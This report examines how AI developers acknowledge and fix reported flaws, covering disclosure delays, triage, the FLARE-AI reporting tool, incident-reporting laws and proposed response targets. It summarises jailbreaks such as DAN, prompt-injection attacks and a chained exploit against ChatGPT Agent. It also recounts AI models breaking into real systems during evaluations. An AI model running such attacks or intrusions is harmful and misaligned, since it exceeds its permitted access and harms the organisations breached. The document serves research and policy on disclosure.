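Bug bounty exclusions cannot explain the GPT-3 delay either, since OpenAI had no bounty program until April 2023. A lack of precedent may have mattered more. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) notes that, as of September 2022, only one entry in the US National Vulnerability Database was known to describe a flaw in a machine-learning model, and that entry concerned an email spam filter.

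### Behavior that was hard to reproduce

*URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes how Uzonyi told OpenAI that ChatGPT had produced what looked like a stranger's medical information during ordinary use. A reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible". It was later reopened because a broader internal review had found a real problem that "occurred only in narrow conditions". The report was given the highest priority rating, and Uzonyi received $2,000.

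Only OpenAI could check whether the chatbot had leaked another user's data, by comparing the output with its records. Retrying the prompt could not have settled this, because a chatbot can invent a convincing medical record, and a real leak between accounts might depend on what someone else was doing at that moment. Uzonyi writes in one place that OpenAI confirmed the data was real, but acknowledges elsewhere that the company did not confirm it.

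The DAN prompt was also unreliable. When CNBC tried it, the chatbot wrote a violent haiku, refused to make it more violent, and dropped the character after a few more questions. An employee who tested the prompt briefly could have concluded that it no longer worked.

Reproducing Grok's image edits took no effort because Grok posted them publicly, but X still took more than two weeks to announce a block.

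### Flaws without a fix

Prompt injection in GPT-3 is the best example of a flaw that nobody could repair. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" it. But Preamble had sent OpenAI suggestions for reducing the risk on May 19, 2022, 16 days after the first report.

Cursor's flaw had a well-known fix, so the lack of one cannot explain that delay. Developers can also block particular prompt injections without solving the general problem. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes links that made ChatGPT run an attacker's prompt as soon as the page loaded. Tenable reported the flaw in April 2025, and OpenAI changed its website so that outside links could no longer submit prompts so easily.

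Developers without a fix have a good reason to be slow to repair a vulnerability, but they can still acknowledge it. OpenAI had no fix for prompt injection in 2022, when it said nothing, or in 2025, when its security chief called the problem unsolved. Something other than engineering must have led the company to speak. By 2025 the flaw was famous, and OpenAI was selling a browser agent whose users needed a warning.

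Company policies support the same conclusion. Piao and colleagues found that only two companies said they excluded AI flaws because they could not patch them, while far more cited a lack of impact.

### Shared responsibility

The invisible-character attacks worked on systems from five companies, none of which is known to have publicly acknowledged the flaw. Each may have expected another to act first. *FLARE-AI* adds that companies do not share reports with one another by default, so reporting a flaw to one developer may not get it reported to the next any sooner.

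Responsibility can also be divided between a model's developer and its customers. Remoteli.io ran the bot that Twitter users hijacked, but only OpenAI could change GPT-3. Companies such as Oracle had a similar excuse with Trojan Source, because either a compiler or a code editor could block the attack.

Waiting for other developers does not explain all of the delays. The jailbreak strings that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 affected several companies, yet Google acknowledged the problem within a week. Cursor's flaw was in its own editor, so the company had no other developer to wait for.

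### The cost of admission

The copyright suits against OpenAI gave it a strong legal reason to say little about training data.

Public facts about an incident can quickly lead to legal trouble. In a more recent case, in July 2026, an OpenAI model under evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. On August 4, State Attorneys General (2026) wrote to OpenAI that, based on facts "already in the public record", it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They asked the company to preserve all its documents about the intrusion. The letter cites news reports and Hugging Face's own timeline, so OpenAI could not have avoided this attention by staying quiet.

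Even knowing about a vulnerability privately can hurt a company if a court or regulator later asks what it knew. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* warns that without settled disclosure rules, organizations "may actively prefer to avoid learning about vulnerabilities" in their AI systems. None of the 11 cases shows a company deliberately avoiding such knowledge.

EchoLeak, a severe flaw in Copilot, is a counterexample. Microsoft confirmed the flaw even though it sells Copilot to businesses that trust the product with confidential files, but by then it could tell customers that they were safe.

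A vulnerability is easier to admit when the developer has a remedy, which may be why some of the quickest admissions came in such cases. OpenAI was able to promise a quick end to ChatGPT's flattery, and Cursor may already have changed its code when it responded to Mindgard. But a remedy doesn't guarantee an admission, since OpenAI never announced its mitigation of the image leak.

The idea that companies delay because admitting a flaw could hurt them fits more of the cases than the other explanations, but it is also the hardest to test. Almost any company could have something to lose, and companies rarely publish their reasons for saying nothing. The other causes leave more evidence, such as a misdirected email or a rejected report.

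### Repair times for conventional software

*SoK*, the November 2026 survey of language models in vulnerability research, provides the best baseline for repair times. In its sample of 1,417 Zero Day Initiative advisories, the median time from report to release ranged from 96 to 119 days, depending on the year.

Google's Chrome browser team was faster, with a median for reports from outsiders of 50 days in 2020–2023, 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026.

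These figures are repair times, not acknowledgment lags. A vendor could take 110 days to repair a bug, announce the bug and the patch together, and have a lag of zero. EchoLeak followed roughly this pattern.

The figures also describe a different kind of problem. Sydney's hostility and ChatGPT's flattery had no faulty line of code to correct, so a developer can only reduce such behavior and decide when it is rare enough. A flaw like prompt injection, which nobody has fixed, would not appear in the medians.

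The comparison is fairer for the data leaks, where the developer could block a particular route. Microsoft took 90 to 150 days to patch EchoLeak, which is ordinary by the Zero Day Initiative's standard. OpenAI took more than eight months to start blocking the image leak. Cursor's flaw was a conventional bug, but Cursor took about 210 days, roughly twice the usual time, if the July 13 date is right.

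### AI-generated reports and triage

AI systems can now find software vulnerabilities and write reports about them, which could overwhelm the people who triage those reports. *SoK* reports that 89,749 new vulnerabilities were published in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, but most records don't list the tools the finder used.

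Many of the people sending reports are also new, so a triage team cannot judge them by their track record. First-time finders received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025.

The quality of reports has varied widely. About 5% of the reports that the open-source project curl received in 2025 described confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 97% at another project, wolfSSL. Curl's maintainer complained in 2025 that most AI-written reports were invalid, but in 2026 described receiving many good ones. Good reports may take even more work than bad ones, because someone has to fix the problems they describe.

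So far, the surge in bug reports has not clearly slowed repairs. The Zero Day Initiative's yearly median stayed in its usual range. Its most recent quarter had a median of 148 days, the highest in the series, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 repaired bugs. Chrome's developers fixed bugs credited to AI systems in 16 to 26 days, faster than they fixed other bugs reported by outsiders.

These medians count only completed repairs, so a backlog could grow without changing them. Projects had fixed 5% of the 3,216 vulnerabilities that Anthropic sent them directly and 25% of the 1,871 that an outside firm reviewed first. But repair rates were already low before AI-written reports. Linux developers fixed, within 90 days, only 26% of the bugs that an automated tool reported in 2019–2023.

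A company overloaded with reports can miss a genuine one. One provider contacted for *The Tragedy of Convenience* said it was "overwhelmed with the volume of scam bug reports" and had mistaken the researchers' email for one of them. The researchers had included detailed steps and either a video or supporting data. The provider's reply gives no evidence that AI wrote the scam reports.

Triage overload is a reasonable worry for AI developers, but the evidence does not yet show that it has lengthened their delays. None of that evidence measures how long they take to answer reports about their own products. Disclosures surged in 2026, too late to explain the delays of 2021–2023. Cursor blamed the first month of its silence on a failed automatic invitation.

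### The developers' case for silence

Developers can fairly argue that most reports do not deserve a public statement. A company that announced every claim before checking it would alarm customers about many flaws that did not exist. Companies on HackerOne judged only 72% of 886 closed reports from XBOW, a skilled AI agent, to be genuine. Many real flaws are also minor, and curl's maintainer sees mostly low- and medium-severity ones.

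DAN supports this argument. Vice reported that users wrote a new version each time OpenAI caught up, so customers would have learned little from a separate notice for every version. OpenAI could still have said once, in December 2022, that role-play prompts could get around its rules.

Duplicate reports are also common, but marking a report as a duplicate is harmless only if the company handled the original properly. Uzonyi sent a second report after the first was closed, and the second was marked as a duplicate.

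Acknowledging a vulnerability early can also help attackers. This risk was serious for GPT-3's prompt injection vulnerability between May and September 2022 because, as The Decoder pointed out, the attack needed no programming knowledge and was easy to copy. Microsoft's silence about EchoLeak was easier to justify because the company was preparing a patch.

The argument that acknowledging a flaw helps attackers does not apply to flaws that everyone can already see. Admitting that ChatGPT flattered people or that Sydney insulted them gave attackers no useful information. By the time X said it would stop Grok from undressing people in photographs, millions of users had already seen how to ask for it.

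Secrecy also protects users only until someone else finds the flaw. *SoK* cites an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of secretly held software vulnerabilities each year. Some recent flaws have been rediscovered much faster. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attacks began before the agreed publication date. *ChatGPT Plugins*, Rehberger's account of the ChatGPT image leak, says that Samoilenko found the flaw at the end of March 2023 and Rehberger found it independently a few days later. After Samoilenko published the attack, OpenAI's silence kept very little from attackers.

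## What faster responses would require

No single reform would speed up every step in handling an AI flaw, because several people have to act before anything changes. The finder has to decide to report the flaw and work out where to send the report. A reviewer has to take it seriously, engineers have to reproduce the flaw, and someone with authority has to decide what to tell the public.

| Step | What would shorten it |
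|---|---|
| Deciding to report | Legal protection for the finder, and rules that clearly cover the flaw |
| Delivering the report | One form that reaches every affected developer |
| Triage | Details of the model, version and service, and a person to appeal to |
| Reproduction | Records of the original output, and a count of how often the flaw appears |
| Public acknowledgment | A deadline that applies even if there is no fix |
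| Mitigation | Staff on call, and a way to switch off a feature or restore an older model |
| Fix | Often new research, which no deadline can guarantee |

Better forms and legal promises help most with the first three steps. They do little for public acknowledgment, which OpenAI withheld in the training-data case even though the right people had read the report.

### The 2025 proposal

Longpre (2025) said in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk to AI safety researchers, that people who find a flaw in an AI system tend to keep quiet, email one company, or post it on social media before anyone else can. People who find conventional software flaws have better options, including legal protection, established reporting platforms and rewards. Longpre said Google alone had paid them $12 million the previous year.

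In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarize a 2025 proposal to give AI researchers similar support. The proposal's 34 authors included people from Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd.

The proposal begins with a standard flaw report. The finder would identify the system, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. The report would also include timestamps and tags to help the developer set priorities. If the flaw appears in a model's output, the finder should say how often. That number would help with unreliable flaws like the DAN prompt, because a reviewer who knew that a prompt worked in 12 of 100 attempts would not dismiss it after three failures.

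The proposal also asks developers to offer safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against a researcher without evidence that the researcher broke the developer's testing rules. Many companies' terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which researchers may need to do to find a flaw.

A safe harbor promise binds only the company that makes it, so a prosecutor or another company could still act against the researcher. The company could also close the account the researcher needs for testing, unless it promises not to. It is hard to tell how much delay safe harbor would prevent, because researchers who stay silent out of fear leave no report from which to measure a delay. None of the researchers in the 11 cases is known to have waited for legal reasons, but those cases include only people who came forward.

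Longpre and Appel want bug bounties to cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Some developers have since partly done this by offering rewards for reports of hijacked agents and the most dangerous jailbreaks. They also propose a reporting page where people can stay anonymous and still answer the developer's questions, which an email address alone does not allow.

The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive reports and send them to everyone who might need to act, such as model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. It would inform the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the delay and handle companies' requests for more time.

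Such a center would have saved the Trojan Source researchers weeks of correspondence. It could also set a publication date without depending on the companies for a bounty. But it would hold details of unrepaired flaws in many products at once, so a leak could do a lot of damage. The center also couldn't make a company admit anything unless a law or contract gave it that power.

### FLARE-AI

Longpre and another group of researchers then built part of this system. *FLARE-AI* describes an open-source website that writes a flaw report from the finder's answers and can send it to many recipients at once.

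The group first compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The number of fields ranged from seven on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on one from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. Longer forms gave reviewers more information but probably discouraged people from finishing them.

Developers told the group that they wanted to know the model, its version, the service through which the finder had used it, and the finder's location, but most forms asked only for the model's name. The service matters because a developer may have blocked an exploit on one service but not another, as with the training-data attack. Only two of the 12 forms, from CERT/CC and Google, asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to. Without that information, a reviewer can't tell which reports are most urgent.

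FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone exploit it on purpose, and does it involve child sexual abuse material? If the answer to the last question is yes, the website directs the person to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence could be a crime. Otherwise, it shows only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

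The finder can download the finished report or send it to selected developers, government agencies and incident databases. The website does not keep a copy, which reduces the risk of a leak. The report is in a format that other software can read, so recipients can load it into their own tracking systems.

The evaluation mostly concerned the form's design. Between June and August 2025, the group consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including nine people at AI developers. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before. They pointed out ambiguous terms and questions that needed an "unknown" option, and the group revised the form. This is good evidence that the form became easier to use, but nobody timed how long developers took to respond. The group leaves the effects on reporting rates and triage to future work.

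OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to the design of FLARE-AI, and several organizations committed to connecting their systems to it. The paper gives no figures for how much FLARE-AI has been used, so it is unclear whether any company has handled a flaw faster because of it. FLARE-AI can email some reports to a company's official address without the company doing any new work, but those reports could still go unread, as PromptArmor's email about the Google Sheets extension may have.

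FLARE-AI would probably have helped most with flaws that affect many developers, such as the invisible-character attacks. It would have made little difference to the ChatGPT image leak, because Rehberger had already discussed the flaw at length with OpenAI.

### A repair within one business day

OpenAI responded much faster to a US government agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI systems in cooperation with their developers. In July 2025 it tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could browse the web and use a computer for its user.

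That September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI initially thought that its other defenses made the vulnerabilities useless. CAISI got past those defenses by combining the vulnerabilities with a prompt injection, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of receiving the report.

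CAISI had several advantages over an ordinary researcher. OpenAI had given it early access to the product, so its staff understood how the parts fitted together. The two organizations were already working together, and CAISI did not have to go through a bounty platform or prove it was serious. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in answering a government agency quickly.

The type of flaw also helped. The attack depended partly on conventional software vulnerabilities, which engineers can correct in code, so OpenAI could block the attack without solving prompt injection in general.

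Developers cannot give everyone early access to unreleased products, because some people would misuse it and competitors would learn from it. But they could extend some of CAISI's other advantages to more researchers. They could give researchers whose reports have been closed the right to a second opinion from an employee who works on the product. The Trojan Source researchers got several rejected reports reconsidered this way. Developers could also provide test accounts filled with fake private data, so that researchers could prove a leak without accessing anyone's real information.

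Faster responses do not always require special access. OpenAI blocked Dropbox's training-data exploit within days, and PromptArmor mainly needed someone at OpenAI to read its report on the log viewer leak.

### Breaches that only insiders could see

Outsiders cannot report a flaw they cannot observe. In 2026, AI models from four companies broke into real computer systems during tests run by Irregular, a firm that measures models' hacking ability before their release. The tests were supposed to take place in a simulation, and the models had been told they had no internet access, but Irregular's system was connected to the internet.

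| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest incidents with Anthropic's models occur |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses a separate incident, the Hugging Face intrusion |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins reviewing its own test records |
| July 24 | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular |
| July 29 | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
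| July 30 | Anthropic publishes an account |
| August 4 | OpenAI publishes an account |
| By August 6 | Meta confirms an incident |
| September 18 | Google confirms its three incidents |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company searched 141,006 test runs after reading about the Hugging Face intrusion. Six runs had led to breaches at three organizations. Anthropic reached two of the three before it published, and neither had noticed anything. Without the review, the incidents might have stayed unknown.

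Anthropic published six days after identifying the incidents, and OpenAI (2026) published six days after it heard from Irregular. *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) covered Meta's case on August 6.

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular said it had notified all "relevant labs" in late July. Google confirmed the incidents about seven weeks later, on the day The Wall Street Journal reported them. Measured from publication, Google's acknowledgment lag was less than a day, although it had known for some 50 days. For flaws like this one, the time since the developer found out is a much better measure than the time since publication.

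Google had some reason not to hurry. Irregular said it had solved the problem before Anthropic's announcement, so nobody needed a warning to stay safe. Google's vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said her team had contacted the affected organizations and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. But other companies that test AI models could have learned from an earlier account, and California legislators held an August 10 hearing on the Hugging Face intrusion without knowing about Google's incidents.

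Irregular's statements did not help the public understand the extent of the problem. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on August 7 the company declined to tell The Record whether other clients had been affected. Irregular later published *Addressing Recent Incidents*, an undated post that apparently came out in August. The post claimed to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". If the August date is right, this claim was wrong, because Google had not yet commented.

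*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the separate announcements were misleading. Four companies losing control of their models sounds like a problem with AI in general, but this was largely one supplier's mistake. A joint announcement would have made that clear. The supplier, Irregular, was in a good position to arrange one because it knew which clients were involved, but it depended on them for business and left the timing to them. A contract could require the supplier and its clients to publish within, say, 14 days of confirming a breach.

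Better monitoring would have saved even more time. The Anthropic incidents went unnoticed for up to three months. In separate tests that deliberately allowed internet access, AISI began an evaluation on July 25 and detected unauthorized activity on July 28. OpenAI reports that AISI contained the activity within about an hour. AISI did not tell OpenAI until August 3, and OpenAI published the next day.

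### What incident-reporting laws require

Laws can set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, including ones that only insiders can see. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for the most advanced AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU has rules too.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and its code of practice |
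| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who gets the report | State emergency office | State oversight office | European Commission's AI Office |
| Published | Only in an anonymized annual summary | Annual reports by the office | No general duty to publish |

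In California, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The statute, reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, shortens the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents, and large developers that break the law face fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

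Few incidents qualify, however. The law mainly covers catastrophic risks, which the committee describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers some cases in which someone steals a model or a developer loses control of one, but generally only if a person is hurt.

Even the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold", a state official told the August hearing, according to Pho (2026) in the Mission Local article *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The Irregular breaches and the 11 flaws in the earlier cases probably didn't meet it either, since they caused no known injuries.

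If an incident does qualify, the public may learn little about it. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The emergency office must summarize the reports once a year, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page lists the first summary as due on January 1, 2027. The summary will combine the incidents and leave out names, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Someone who used an affected product in February might read about the problem eleven months later and not recognize it as the one that affected them.

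New York's deadline is much shorter. The RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred, but this lets them decide when the 72 hours begin. The law was not yet in force at the time of the Irregular breaches, and it might not have covered them anyway because its approach resembles California's.

The EU rules come closest to covering the breaches. Under the code of practice, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta did not. If the breaches counted as serious, Google's report would have been due in early August. It is uncertain whether they did, or whether EU rules apply to a test that may have taken place entirely outside Europe. Even if the rules applied, Google would have had to tell only the AI Office, not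 the public.

A separate EU rule, Article 73 of the AI Act, covers incidents with high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. In July 2026, lawmakers postponed the duties for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

Therefore, none of these laws sets a deadline for public acknowledgment. A confidential report can help a government notice a pattern or check a company's account, but users learn no more from it than they do when a developer privately confirms receiving a vulnerability report.

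The incidents of 2026 increased pressure for stricter rules. OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

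A lower threshold would bring in more incident reports, but the state would need more staff to read them. A simpler change would be to keep the threshold and require developers to publish a short notice once they have contained an incident.

### The costs of speed

Faster responses can produce more false alarms. Irregular had this problem in its own monitoring, because models in a hacking test are supposed to behave like attackers and existing tools flag most of what they do. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations led to an incident. At that rate, a monitor that caught every real incident but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would produce at least 100 false alarms for each real one. Staff who have to clear them quickly may start dismissing them without looking.

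If a developer has to confirm or deny every report within a few days, a reviewer who is short of time can close a difficult report as not reproducible and still meet the deadline. Responses would look faster, but real flaws could go unacknowledged. The rules should therefore let reviewers answer that they have not yet reproduced the flaw, provided they give a date for the next update.

Quick public statements can also be wrong, as when Mikhail Parakhin denied that Microsoft had received complaints about Sydney's hostility. Anthropic handled this risk better in July 2026 by saying that its account reflected its current understanding, and on August 3 it corrected the name of a test. However, it published before it had managed to reach one of the three organizations its models had broken into. Anthropic limited the harm by not naming any of them, but the organization it had not reached could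 have learned of the breach from the news without realizing it was the victim.

Faster responses can also lead to hasty filters, because blocking a whole category of requests is usually quicker than telling harmful ones from harmless ones. Microsoft's five-turn limit on Bing conversations and Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 both interfered with harmless use. These measures may have been reasonable in an emergency, but a developer that has met its deadline has less reason to refine them. One remedy is to give each emergency filter an expiry date, after which the developer must either narrow it or justify keeping it. The developer should also publish an estimate of how many harmless requests the filter blocks.

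Disclosing a flaw before it is repaired is most dangerous when other companies share it, a risk that Longpre and Appel warn about. Anthropic's prompt disclosure of the Irregular breaches did not endanger anyone else, because Irregular had already dealt with the problem. If it had not, the disclosure could have pointed attackers to an insecure system that several other companies were using.

This is a good argument for a short, coordinated delay while a flaw is still secret. Once the flaw is public, the developer can usually confirm it and suggest a precaution without telling attackers anything new.

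### Possible targets

The targets below are inferences from the cases, repair times for conventional software, and advice from agencies such as CISA. No law or industry standard sets them.

| Step | Clock starts when | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The report arrives | A person replies within 3 business days |
| First decision | The report arrives | Within 10 business days, the developer confirms the flaw, rejects the report with reasons, or says it has not yet reproduced the flaw |
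| Acknowledgment of a public flaw | The developer learns that the flaw is public | 7 days |
| Acknowledgment of a private flaw | The developer receives the report | When it releases a mitigation, or after 90 days if that comes first |
| Mitigation of a public flaw | The developer learns that the flaw is public | 14 days, with advice for users in the meantime |
| Mitigation of a private flaw | The developer receives the report | 90 days |

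Acknowledging receipt of a report within three business days is already common advice, and Anthropic promises to do it. The ten-day limit for a first decision would have exposed the problem with Mindgard's report to Cursor in December, weeks before Mindgard resorted to LinkedIn.

A seven-day target for acknowledging a public flaw is demanding but realistic. OpenAI admitted ChatGPT's flattery in three days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI took six days to publish accounts of the Irregular breaches. Counting from the first public report, developers would clearly have met the target for only three of the 11 flaws: ChatGPT's flattery, EchoLeak and Cursor's malicious folders. Microsoft would have missed it by a day with Sydney, counting from the launch.

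Response time for a public flaw is measured from when the developer finds out about it, because a company cannot respond to an obscure forum post it has never seen. An email from a reporter should count as finding out. A complaint on the company's own support forum should count too, because that gives the company a reason to read the forum.

Developers did somewhat better on mitigation. At least four of the 11 flaws had a mitigation within 14 days of the first public report: ChatGPT's training-data leak, ChatGPT's flattery, EchoLeak and Grok's image edits. Cursor's flaw may have been a fifth. But the change to Grok only restricted image generation by its account to paying users, so a 14-day target should count a mitigation only if it stops the published exploit for everyone who can use the product.

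A 90-day target for private flaws is a little shorter than the typical repair time in the Zero Day Initiative's data. Microsoft might have missed it with EchoLeak, depending on the exact dates. A developer that needs more time could ask the finder or an independent coordinator for an extension, as companies do now.

A developer should not publish details of a jailbreak that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it can say that it has confirmed one and is working on it. There is no target for a fix because some flaws have no known fix. For those, the developer could instead publish an update every 90 days on what still works and what users should avoid.

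Developers would have to publish results in a way that doesn't hide neglected reports. Suppose a company receives 100 valid reports, acknowledges 60 in five days and never answers the rest. The median for the reports it acknowledged is five days, but it met the seven-day target only 60% of the time. The percentage is the better figure because it counts unanswered reports as failures. The company should also publish how many rejected reports it later reopened, so that it gains nothing by closing difficult ones early.

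Someone outside the company would need to check its dates. Timestamps in a standard flaw report would help, especially if the finder sent a copy to CERT/CC or another coordinator at the same time. The coordinator could then compare the company's figures with its own records without publishing the reports.
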